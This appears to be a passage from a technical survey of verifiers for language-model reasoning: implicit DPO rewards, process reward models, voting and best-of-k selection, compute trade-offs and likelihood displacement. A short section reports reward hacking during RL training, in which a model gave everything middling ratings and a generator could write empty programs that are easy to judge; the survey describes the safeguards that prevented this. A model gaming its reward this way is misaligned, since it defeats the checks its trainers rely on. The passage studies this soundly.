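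### Sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on particular words. They look at how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other solution $\bar y$. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that training changes only the model's last layer. For a model with an added output, the change is proportional to

$$h(x,\bar y)\cdot\big[h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)\big]$$

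The score goes up if the new solution's representation is more like that of the correct solution than that of the incorrect solution to the same problem. Since representations tend to reflect meaning, a reworded version of the correct solution should also score higher.

For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new solution and one from a training solution. For a token $a$ in the new solution and a token $b$ in the correct one, the similarity of the two contexts is multiplied by

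$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-P_b(a)-P_a(b)+\sum_{v}P_a(v)\,P_b(v)$$

Here $P_a$ and $P_b$ are the model's next-token probabilities at the two positions, and the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the correct solution to Dean's problem ends with "He has 21 dollars left". At the last word, the model gives 60% probability to "left" and 30% to "remaining", and spreads the rest thinly over many other words. For a new solution that also ends with "left", $\rho$ is $1-0.6-0.6+0.45=0.25$. For one that ends with "remaining", it is $-0.3-0.6+0.45=-0.45$. Because the two words compete for the same probability, training on the first wording lowers the score of the second, although they mean the same thing.

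In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward never does better than chance on pairs of tokens it hasn't trained on. A model with an added output can rank them correctly if its representations are good enough.

They first tested this on statements that a model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On reworded versions, the added output's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit reward's was about 2%. Random guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the implicit reward's ranking, as expected when $\rho$ is negative.

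The larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The figures below are the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly. Both kinds of model trained on the same pairs with the same loss.

| Training data | Test data | Added output | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | New examples from the same set | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat preferences | The same responses, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
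| Chat preferences | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same set | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit rewards did worse than the added output when the wording changed, but equally well or better when the subject changed. Their 10-point lead on mathematics and code is striking, but it comes from models trained on chat, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason for it to future work. The results for models trained on mathematics are closer to V-STaR's situation. In those results, the implicit reward was as good as the added output on familiar data, but close to chance on a different mathematics set.

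Razin and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the gap. It remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they let the added output use the representations of all the tokens instead of only the last. Their main conclusions about added outputs also held for Yes/No verifiers, which take their score from one extra token instead of the solution's own words.

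Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already found a similar pattern on chat and summarisation. The added output beat the implicit reward in 52% of comparisons on familiar data and over 90% on unfamiliar data, where the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most. The implicit reward also did worse when the models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. This is some evidence against the idea that implicit rewards work well after a change of subject, although news and Reddit summaries are much closer to each other than chat and mathematics.

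The difference carried over into training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model. The final model's win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% with the added output and 11.1% with the implicit reward. None of their experiments involved reasoning problems.

For a DPO verifier, it is worth rewording some held-out solutions and checking that their ranking stays the same. Changing the generator's format between training and use could do as much harm as changing the problems.

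### Scores for individual steps

One advantage of the implicit reward is that it splits into a score for every token:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

A step's score is the sum of its token scores. In the earlier numerical example, the log-ratio was −3 for Dean's correct solution and −13 for the incorrect one. If the two solutions share their text up to the 11, that text must contribute the same amount to both, say −2. The rest of the correct solution then contributes −1, while stopping too early contributes −11 to the incorrect one. The step scores therefore locate the mistake, even though the training labels didn't mark where it was.

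A process reward model scores the steps of a solution, and training one usually requires labels for those steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a common form of label, the position of the first wrong step, which avoids having to judge the steps that build on an error. Math-Shepherd labels steps automatically by sampling several continuations from each step and checking how often they reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight continuations from each, labelling one solution requires sampling 80 continuations.

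Yuan, Li and colleagues showed that a model trained only on final answers can be used in the same way, and called it an implicit process reward model. In their comparison, Math-Shepherd took about 38.8 times as much compute for data collection and training as the implicit model.

Their theoretical argument concerns the running total of the token scores, $q_t$. They prove that

$$q_t=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\;\middle|\;x,\,y_{\le t}\right]$$

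The average is over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution from that point, so the score of an unfinished solution reflects the scores of its possible endings. This score lies between their ordinary average, which it approaches as $\beta$ grows, and their maximum, which it approaches as $\beta$ shrinks.

This is less helpful than it sounds because the equation holds for any model $\pi$, including an untrained one, so it doesn't show whether the scores are right. Also, at the value they used, $\beta=0.05$, the result is close to the maximum. If a correct ending is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, a half-finished solution with a 50% chance of success gets 0.97, and one with a 0.1% chance still gets 0.65.

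The method still worked well for choosing solutions. The DPO version averaged 50.4% on MATH-500, compared with 47.8% for a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd trained on the same problems and solutions. Training the implicit reward as a yes/no classifier gave 48.4%. That version could learn from a single solution per problem, where no pairs exist. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the DPO version did not help.

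But these tests only measure whether the verifier picks a good complete solution. A model could do that well and still locate the error in the wrong step. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, point out that training on final answers constrains only the total, which can be divided among the tokens in many ways. In Dean's case, a model could put the whole −11 on the word "Answer" or on a line break, and the loss would not change.

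They tested this on ProcessBench, which asks a verifier to find the first wrong step in a solution. Scores are F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that balances finding errors with recognising error-free solutions. The solutions had a different format from the verifiers' training data. Their remedy, IPVRM, applies the correct or incorrect label at every token instead of only to the total. For each position $t$, it takes the average log-ratio per token so far,

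$$\bar v_t=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

and trains it to be above a positive margin in correct solutions and below the negative of that margin in incorrect ones. This is close to what Cobbe and colleagues did in 2021, when they had their classifier predict correctness after every token.

| Model and test | DPO | Implicit, yes/no labels | IPVRM |
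|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, finding the first error | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, choosing a solution | 26.3 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, finding the first error | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, choosing a solution | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 |

The new loss helped much more with finding errors than with choosing solutions, and more for the small model than for the large one. So a DPO verifier's step scores have some value, but good best-of-k results don't show that they are accurate. Gao and colleagues also found a trade-off on the two small models they tested: weighting early tokens more heavily improved error finding, while weighting late ones more heavily improved the choice of solutions.

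### PRIME and the use of step scores in training

Step scores are appealing for reinforcement learning because a single label for a long solution doesn't show which part to change. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called PRIME. The generator writes solutions, the answer check labels them, and the implicit process reward model trains on those labels. The generator then learns from both the token scores and the labels. PRIME compares these rewards with those of the other solutions to the same problem (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024).

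PRIME's main practical advantage is that it can update the verifier throughout training. A fixed verifier would increasingly have to score solutions unlike those it was trained on, and collecting new step labels to update it would be expensive. PRIME needs only the labels that the answer check already provides, and it skips the separate reward-model training stage.

Cui and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math and report an average improvement of 15.1% over the SFT model. The resulting model beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version on seven benchmarks with a tenth of its training data. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the step scores, because reinforcement learning on the final answers alone would also have improved the SFT model.

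Gao and colleagues compared PRIME with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that rewards each solution relative to others for the same problem, here using only the answer check. PRIME's step scores raised the average result on five mathematics benchmarks by less than a percentage point on two Qwen models, from 14.5% to 15.2% on Qwen3-0.6B and from 33.5% to 34.4% on Qwen3-8B. They lowered it slightly on two small Llama models, from 4.2% to 3.9% and from 9.8% to 9.2%. GRPO with IPVRM's scores did better than PRIME on all four models, which suggests that the quality of PRIME's scores was part of the problem.

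### Reasoning verifiers since 2025

Some recent verifiers combine written critiques with scores for individual steps. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes one of these, GenPRM, which is trained by SFT on critiques and correctness labels that other models generated for solutions to MATH problems.

*ScalePRM* (2025) gives a cleaner test of critiques. It trained a 7-billion-parameter generator by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a step verifier. The generator averaged 47.4% over six benchmarks when the verifier wrote critiques and 44.1% when it gave only verdicts. PRIME averaged 43.6% in the same comparison. Training the verifier didn't require known answers, so the approach could extend to problems that can't be scored by checking the answer.

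The verifier's compute time is harder to ignore in training than at test time, since the verifier has to score every solution the generator writes. In *PRPO* (2026), adding a 7-billion-parameter step verifier made each training step 73% longer for a 1.5-billion-parameter generator. That verifier outputs only numbers, so one that writes critiques would take even longer.

Instead of writing critiques at test time, one can sample more solutions. GenRM reduced the number of candidates needed on MATH from 32 to about 5, but at 32 critiques per candidate, it also has to write 160 critiques. If a critique is as long as a solution and both models are the same size, that makes 165 texts to generate instead of 32. Writing critiques therefore saves compute only if the generator is several times larger than the verifier, or if a few critiques per candidate are enough. It seems plausible that a few are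 enough, since Zhang and colleagues found that averaging just two critiques beat using the model's single most likely one.

For a new project, a Yes/No verifier is a sensible starting point. It uses every labelled solution, processes each candidate once, and doesn't depend on the solution's exact wording as much as DPO does. It can also be trained to write critiques later if the mistakes prove too subtle for a single verdict. A DPO verifier is still worth trying when the generator and verifier share a base model and the format stays fixed, as in V-STaR. A fair comparison of the two would use the same labelled solutions and total compute, and include some candidates from a generator whose solutions neither verifier was trained on.

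## Selecting an answer with the verifier and measuring the gain

Once a verifier has scored the candidates, the system needs a rule for turning the scores into one answer. V-STaR used best-of-k, which is the simplest rule but often not the most accurate.

### Best-of-k, majority voting and weighted voting

Best-of-k goes by the single highest score, majority voting (also called self-consistency) by the number of candidates with each answer, and weighted voting by each answer's total score. The three rules can all disagree. Suppose a generator writes six solutions to Dean's problem and a verifier gives them these (invented) scores between 0 and 1:

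| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 21 | 0.8, 0.7 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 17 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |

Majority voting picks 11, the common mistake. Best-of-6 picks 17, which is what the toys cost. Only weighted voting picks 21.

This example is designed to favour weighted voting, but real results often look similar. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier-style verifier on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, then used it to choose among 32 solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Of the four benchmarks, GPQA consists of difficult science questions and the other three test mathematics.

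| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |

On all three mathematics benchmarks, best-of-32 did worse than choosing the most common answer without the verifier. Weighted voting did better than both. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that with 128 candidates, best-of-k trailed weighted voting by an even larger margin, more than 10 points on average.

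Verifier scores also help when there are very few candidates. If there are only two solutions and their answers differ, majority voting ties, and the scores can break the tie. With two samples per problem on MATH-500, *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) reports 70.0% for majority voting and 72.7% for weighted voting.

Weighted voting still depends on how often the generator finds the right answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) shows many GSM8K and MATH problems where the generator produces correct solutions too rarely for them to win a vote. Suppose 5% of solutions are correct and score 1 each, while 30% share the same wrong answer and score 0.5 each. Among 1,000 candidates, the wrong answer's total is about 150 and the right answer's is about 50. Adding candidates makes the wrong answer more certain to win, whereas best-of-k would pick a correct solution as soon as one appeared. *Best-of-Majority*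 (2025) proves that weighted voting can stay below the best achievable result no matter how many samples it uses, even when the scores are exact.

Both kinds of voting also need final answers that a program can compare, which rules out most code. They can fail when a question has several right answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator that is right 60% of the time, with its right answers split evenly among four possibilities. Each right answer gets 15% of the votes, so a single wrong answer with the remaining 40% wins. In the paper's experiments on causal reasoning, an invalid answer was the single most common one in 39% of the 576 sets of candidates that included at least one valid answer.

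### Estimating best-of-k accuracy

Hosseini and colleagues measure best-of-k, how often the verifier's top choice among k solutions is correct, by averaging over every possible subset of k solutions from a larger set of N candidates. This takes less sampling and gives a less noisy result than repeatedly drawing k new solutions and checking the top choice.

To derive their formula, sort the candidates from the highest score to the lowest and number them from 1 to N. Let $z_j$ be 1 if candidate $j$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. Candidate $j$ is the verifier's choice whenever the k chosen candidates include it and the other k − 1 all come from the N − j candidates ranked below it. Counting those cases and dividing by the number of ways to choose k from N gives

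$$\text{best-of-}k=\sum_{j=1}^{N-k+1} z_j\,\binom{N-j}{k-1}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

For example, a verifier might rank four candidates that are, from best to worst, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. Two of the four are correct, so pass@1 is 1/2. There are six ways to choose two candidates, and only one pair has no correct solution, so pass@2 is 5/6. The verifier picks the first candidate in three pairs and the third in one, so best-of-2 is 4/6. This is lower than pass@2 because the verifier ranks the second candidate, which is wrong, above the third, which is correct.

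The distance to pass@k is a measure of the verifier. Choosing at random would score 1/2 here and choosing perfectly would score 5/6, so this verifier achieved half of the possible gain:

$$\frac{\text{best-of-}k-\text{pass@}1}{\text{pass@}k-\text{pass@}1}=\frac{4/6-3/6}{5/6-3/6}=\frac12$$

Dividing best-of-k by pass@k gives a more flattering figure, 80%, but random choice would get 60% by that measure.

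The same calculation works for voting. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a case where Llama 3 8B solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time and majority voting levels off near 43%. With thousands of samples, pass@k reaches 98%, so voting achieves less than a quarter of the possible gain. A verifier that accepts only sound reasoning may be unable to achieve all of the rest, because a few of the correct answers among thousands of samples will come from faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

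The estimator assumes that no two scores are equal, which is reasonable for log-probabilities but not for ratings from 1 to 10. For tied candidates, replacing each $z_j$ with the group's average gives the result of breaking ties at random. The top-ranked candidate has a weight of k/N, so with 128 candidates and k = 64, it determines half of the result for that problem. Averaging over many problems is therefore important, even though the formula is exact.

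Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem and then averaged. If the formula for independent attempts is applied to Llama's average success rate of 27%, it predicts that ten attempts will solve 96% of the problems. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### Why more candidates can hurt

Even a rare verifier error can matter when there are many candidates. Suppose one wrong solution in 1,000 outscores every correct one. The chance of at least one such solution appearing is 0.5% among 5 wrong candidates and 39% among 500.

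If the generator is right half the time and the verifier makes no other mistakes, the accuracy of best-of-k is

$$0.9995^k-0.4995^k$$

The first term is the chance that none of the candidates is one of these misleading solutions. The second subtracts the chance that every candidate is an ordinary wrong solution. Accuracy is 50% with one candidate and 99.4% with 10, but it falls to 95% with 100 and 61% with 1,000. The verifier is the same throughout and ranks almost every pair correctly.

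Iyengar gives the general formula. If $p$ is the chance that a solution is correct, $Y$ is the score of a random correct solution, and $H(Y)$ is the share of all solutions that score lower, then

$$\text{best-of-}k=k\,p\;\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y)^{k-1}\big]$$

A correct candidate is selected if the other k − 1 all score lower. As k grows, only the very highest scores matter, and accuracy approaches the proportion of solutions with those scores that are correct. A verifier that is good on average can therefore still fail with many candidates if its highest scores are less reliable than those just below.

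This is probably what Cobbe and colleagues saw in 2021. With their 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy on GSM8K rose as the number of candidates increased to 400 and then declined, which they attributed to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They found a partial remedy in taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions. With 100 candidates, it worked best to include the top 3 to 5, and with 3,200, about the top 30. Voting helps because a single misleading solution that could win best-of-k can't win a vote among 30 unless others share its answer.

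A verifier that only accepts or rejects solutions, such as a set of unit tests, limits how accurate the selected answer can be. For example, a generator might solve a problem 20% of the time, with a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the verifier would accept 18 correct ones and 8 wrong ones on average, so a random accepted solution would be correct 69% of the time, however many the generator writes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out that more compute can't remove this limit. It also finds that when a wrong answer is worse than no answer, the best number of attempts is often below 10.

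The ceiling also depends on the generator. Iyengar compared the tests in HumanEval with a stricter set, using programs written by 17 models. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, so an error rate measured on one generator doesn't carry over to another.

### More solutions or more checking

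A system with a fixed amount of compute can write more solutions or check each one more thoroughly. If writing a critique takes λ times as much compute as writing a solution, then S solutions with V critiques each cost as much as

$$S\,(1+\lambda V)$$

solutions without critiques. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, used this to compare majority voting with a verifier that writes critiques. Their critiques could be twice as long as the solutions, so 32 critiques made each candidate 65 times as expensive.

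With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, the verifier matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. But when Singhi and colleagues included the compute used for critiques, the verifier needed 8 times as much compute as voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on AIME 2025, the verifier also needed more compute than voting, 4 times as much to match it and 16 times as much to beat it by 2.5%.

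Critiques helped more on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, they improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms. On AIME 2024, a verifier trained only on MATH nearly doubled voting's accuracy, though this took 256 times as much compute. Voting stops improving after a certain number of samples, so critiques can use compute that would no longer improve voting.

These comparisons probably understate what a verifier can do, because Singhi and colleagues selected answers by best-of-k without combining the verifier's scores with votes. Montgomery and colleagues combined the two, using both their own small verifier and Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that writes critiques. Scoring 32 solutions with the small verifier added 2% to the compute for generating them, while one Heimdall critique per solution added over 150%.

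On AIME 2025, the small verifier with more solutions did better at moderate budgets than Heimdall with two critiques per solution. Heimdall did better only when the budget exceeded the amount needed to generate about 35 solutions. The small verifier led by 15.3 points with a limit of 13.8 minutes, but by only 2.8 points with a limit of 15.7 minutes.

Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grew in proportion to $C^{0.57}$, where $C$ is the total compute, and the best number of critiques per solution grew in proportion to $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the compute, it would therefore be best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

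This ratio doesn't hold in general, however. Iyengar tested extra checks by having eight language models judge solutions by Llama 3.1 70B. On GPQA, using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and by 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, it made almost no difference.

The reason is that the judges make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote makes such answers more likely to pass. Using nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, by contrast, the acceptance rate of wrong answers fell by a quarter. Iyengar recommends measuring this effect on a small labelled sample before dividing the budget. Doing so brought accuracy to within 0.8 points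 of the best possible division in every setting tested.

A verifier can't select a correct answer when every candidate is wrong, so *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) proposes using the verifier's findings to write better candidates as well as to rank the existing ones.

### Comparing solutions in pairs

A DPO verifier learns from pairs of solutions but scores each one separately. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) have the verifier read two solutions together. They argue that a model has no fixed scale for judging a solution by itself. On one programming problem, a model rating 16 solutions separately gave 12 of them a score of 10 out of 10, although only 4 were correct.

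In V1, the model that wrote the solutions compares two at a time and rates each from 1 to 10. The solution with the higher rating wins, and each comparison is weighted in proportion to the difference between the ratings, with a small minimum weight for near-ties. A solution's score is its weighted share of wins. For example, if a solution wins one comparison 9–3 and loses another 6–7, the comparisons have weights of 6/9 and 1/9. Its score is 6/7, or 0.86, although it won only half of its comparisons.

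Comparing every pair of 16 solutions would take 120 comparisons, so V1 makes only 16, 32 or 48 of them, in two phases. In the first phase, it gives every solution a minimum number of comparisons. The second phase works like a Swiss-system chess tournament, in which players with similar results play each other. V1 repeatedly ranks the solutions and compares neighbours in the ranking that it hasn't yet compared, since those comparisons provide the most information about the order.

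Singh and colleagues compared this with rating each solution once. Both methods chose from 16 candidates unless the table gives another number.

| Model and test | Separate ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, CodeContests | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, CodeContests | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SWE-bench Lite (8 candidates) | 28.3% | 33.3% |

CodeContests is a set of competition programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite has 300 real bug reports and requests from Python projects. Taking the first candidate solved 26.3% of SWE-bench Lite. Measured against that baseline, comparing candidates in pairs gained more than three times as much as rating them separately. Comparing in pairs also beat separate ratings on HMMT, a mathematics competition for school students, by 10.0 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 6.7 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The HMMT set has only 30 problems,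 so these differences amount to three problems and two problems respectively.

As with critiques, hard problems benefited most. On the hard problems in a recent edition of LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B's score rose from 40.2% with one sample to 63.9% with 48 comparisons. On the easy problems, it already scored 99.3% with one sample. The choice of pairs had a smaller effect. Over the whole benchmark, random pairing scored 72.5% and V1's pairing scored 76.3%, a difference of five problems out of 131.

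With the same total of 64 model calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct also averaged higher on the programming benchmarks when it compared solutions in pairs (about 45%) than when it rated them separately (33%). But a call that reads two solutions takes more compute than a call that reads one. Each solution also gets six ratings from 48 comparisons of 16 solutions, while the baseline rates each solution once. Averaging six separate ratings per solution in the baseline would show how much of the gain comes from comparison itself. The baseline is also a prompted model giving whole-number ratings, so these results don't show that V1 would beat a trained verifier such as V-STaR's.

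Singh and colleagues trained models using reinforcement learning on programming problems. One model learned to solve problems and compare its own solutions, and another learned to rate them one at a time. With 16 candidates, the model that compared solutions scored 53.9% on a LiveCodeBench test, and the model that rated them scored 47.4%. Training on comparisons also raised pass@1 by 2.7 to 8.7 points over reinforcement learning on solutions alone.

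This training needed two safeguards. The model is rewarded for a rating only if the rating is close to the truth, because it otherwise learned to give everything a middling score. Each pair must also include a correct solution. Without this rule, the generator could write empty programs, which are easy to rate as wrong.

A knockout tournament is simpler and needs only 15 comparisons for 16 candidates. But if only one candidate is correct, it has to win four matches in a row. With a verifier that is right 90% of the time, it would have a 66% chance of doing so. To improve these odds, *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) has several verifiers vote on every match, each judging a different aspect. Three verifiers with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise the chance to 89%, though the gain would be smaller if they shared mistakes.

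### What a fair evaluation has to report

Papers should report a verifier's result alongside pass@1 and pass@k for the same candidates, and state the compute used for both generation and checking. Competing methods should get the same total compute. Matching only the number of candidates is enough when comparing two verifiers that use equal compute, but it doesn't account for most of the compute spent on writing critiques.

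Majority voting is the minimum baseline when answers can be compared with each other. For code, the simplest substitute is choosing a candidate at random. Beating majority voting doesn't prove that a verifier selects well, because a strong verifier may solve the problem itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, separates selecting from solving by accepting only answers that are among the candidates and measuring how much the verifier gains from seeing them.

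The test problems must be new to both the generator and the verifier. Montgomery and colleagues removed training problems whose text closely resembled that of any test problem. The number of candidates and other settings should also be chosen on separate problems, since choosing whichever setting scores best on the test set exaggerates the gain. At least one test should come from a different subject. In Iyengar's comparison, choosing by the combined score of many verifiers reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500, well above the language-model judges, but the same method scored about 43% on GPQA, worse than a single verdict from one judge.

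A verifier can add little on easy problems, where most candidates are already correct, so an average dominated by them hides its gain on harder ones. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports accuracy only on problems with both correct and incorrect candidates, and separates those where correct candidates are in the minority. Voting usually fails on these minority-correct problems, so they are the best test of what a verifier adds.

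Hard benchmarks are often small, though. Montgomery and colleagues give error margins of about half a point for their AIME results, but these reflect only the variation from redrawing candidates for the same 30 problems. Weighted voting beat majority voting on AIME 2025 by 2.2 points, which is less than one problem.

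## Training the generator on the same pairs with DPO

A verifier only has to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. A generator has to write them, so its accuracy depends on the total probability it gives to correct solutions, which DPO doesn't measure. As an illustration, suppose a generator trains on pairs in which 21 beats 11 on Dean's problem, and its answers change like this:

| Final answer | Before DPO | After DPO |
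|---|---|---|
| 21 (correct) | 20% | 10% |
| 11 | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anything else | 30% | 89.5% |

If each row stood for a single solution, the DPO loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.517 with $\beta=0.1$. The model is now a better verifier, because it gives 21 twenty times the probability of 11, but it solves the problem half as often. Similarly, V-STaR's verifier got worse at writing solutions as it got better at ranking them.

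The margin, which is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's, is therefore a poor guide to a generator's ability. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained three families of 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at many values of $\beta$. For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the margin and performance on logic questions was −0.91, so choosing the version with the largest margin would tend to yield a model that reasons poorly.

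### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* for cases where preferred responses become less probable during training. Other responses must then become more probable. They call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. It does no harm if a correct solution loses probability to a reworded copy of itself. But as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, only a few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, so the lost probability can easily go to wrong ones.

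Displacement happens even in very simple cases. Razin and colleagues ran DPO on a single prompt that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, with one token as the preferred response and another as the rejected one. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and "No" and "Never" became more likely.

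The cause lies in how a model scores tokens. It has a list of numbers $W_z$ for every token $z$, multiplies these by the numbers in its hidden representation of the text so far, and adds up the results. A DPO step on a pair of single tokens moves the hidden representation in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. The log-probability of any other token $z$ then changes in proportion to

$$W_z\cdot\big(W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\big)$$

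plus an amount that is the same for all those tokens.

Suppose each token had only two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−2, 1). If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, training moves the hidden representation in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (1, −1), or more agreement and less emphasis. Moving it by that amount raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the score of "No" by 1. Training also adjusts the numbers for "No" and "Never", which pushes "No" back up, so "No" doesn't always end up lower. It tends to fall further when its numbers are similar to those of the rejected token.

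In longer responses, the text before each token also matters. The opening that Dean's two solutions share cancels out of the DPO loss, but their text is still similar after they diverge. "Answer:" comes right after the 11 in the incorrect solution and a step later, after the 21, in the correct one. The hidden representations at those two points are probably similar, so training against "Answer:" after the 11 also makes it less likely after the 21, where it belongs.

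Some of the lost probability goes to outputs the model was already likely to produce. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this effect, known as squeezing, in a 410-million-parameter model, where probability concentrates on high-confidence outputs while the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely. If a generator's most likely solution contains a mistake that isn't in any of the pairs, squeezing could make that mistake more common.

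### Finding the risky pairs

Razin and colleagues turned their analysis into a test for individual pairs, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Write $S^+$ for the sum of the model's hidden representations over all the tokens of the preferred response, and $S^-$ for the same sum over the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES}=S^+\cdot S^- - \lVert S^+\rVert^2$$

A higher score means a greater risk of displacement. For example, suppose that $S^+$ has two components instead of thousands and equals (3, 1). A rejected response at (3, 2) gives a score of 11 − 10 = 1, and a rejected response at (1, −2) gives 1 − 10 = −9, so the first pair is riskier.

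The sums grow with response length. If the rejected response at (3, 2) were twice as long, its sum might be (6, 4), and the score would rise from 1 to 12. Razin and colleagues therefore use a length-corrected score when they filter data.

The CHES score relies on simplifications, including the assumption that training can change each hidden representation directly, so Razin and colleagues tested it. They ranked the pairs in two chat datasets by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, training on higher-scoring groups always reduced the probability of the preferred responses more, and training on the lowest-scoring groups increased it. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict displacement, so a pair of similarly worded solutions is not necessarily risky.

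Filtering by CHES worked well in a test on refusing unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each request, with refusals preferred. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to teach refusal. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when more pairs were kept, the refusal rate fell again.

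None of these experiments involved reasoning problems, where such strict filtering could discard the pairs that best isolate a mistake. The solutions in those pairs differ in a single step, so they may well have similar hidden representations. A generator trained only on very different pairs might not learn what went wrong in Dean's incorrect solution.

### Keeping correct solutions probable

The most direct remedy is to add SFT on the correct solution to the DPO loss. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* trains the generator with

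$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y^+\mid x)}{|y^+|}$$

where $|y^+|$ is the number of tokens in the correct solution and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the SFT term. The paper uses $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ on GSM8K.

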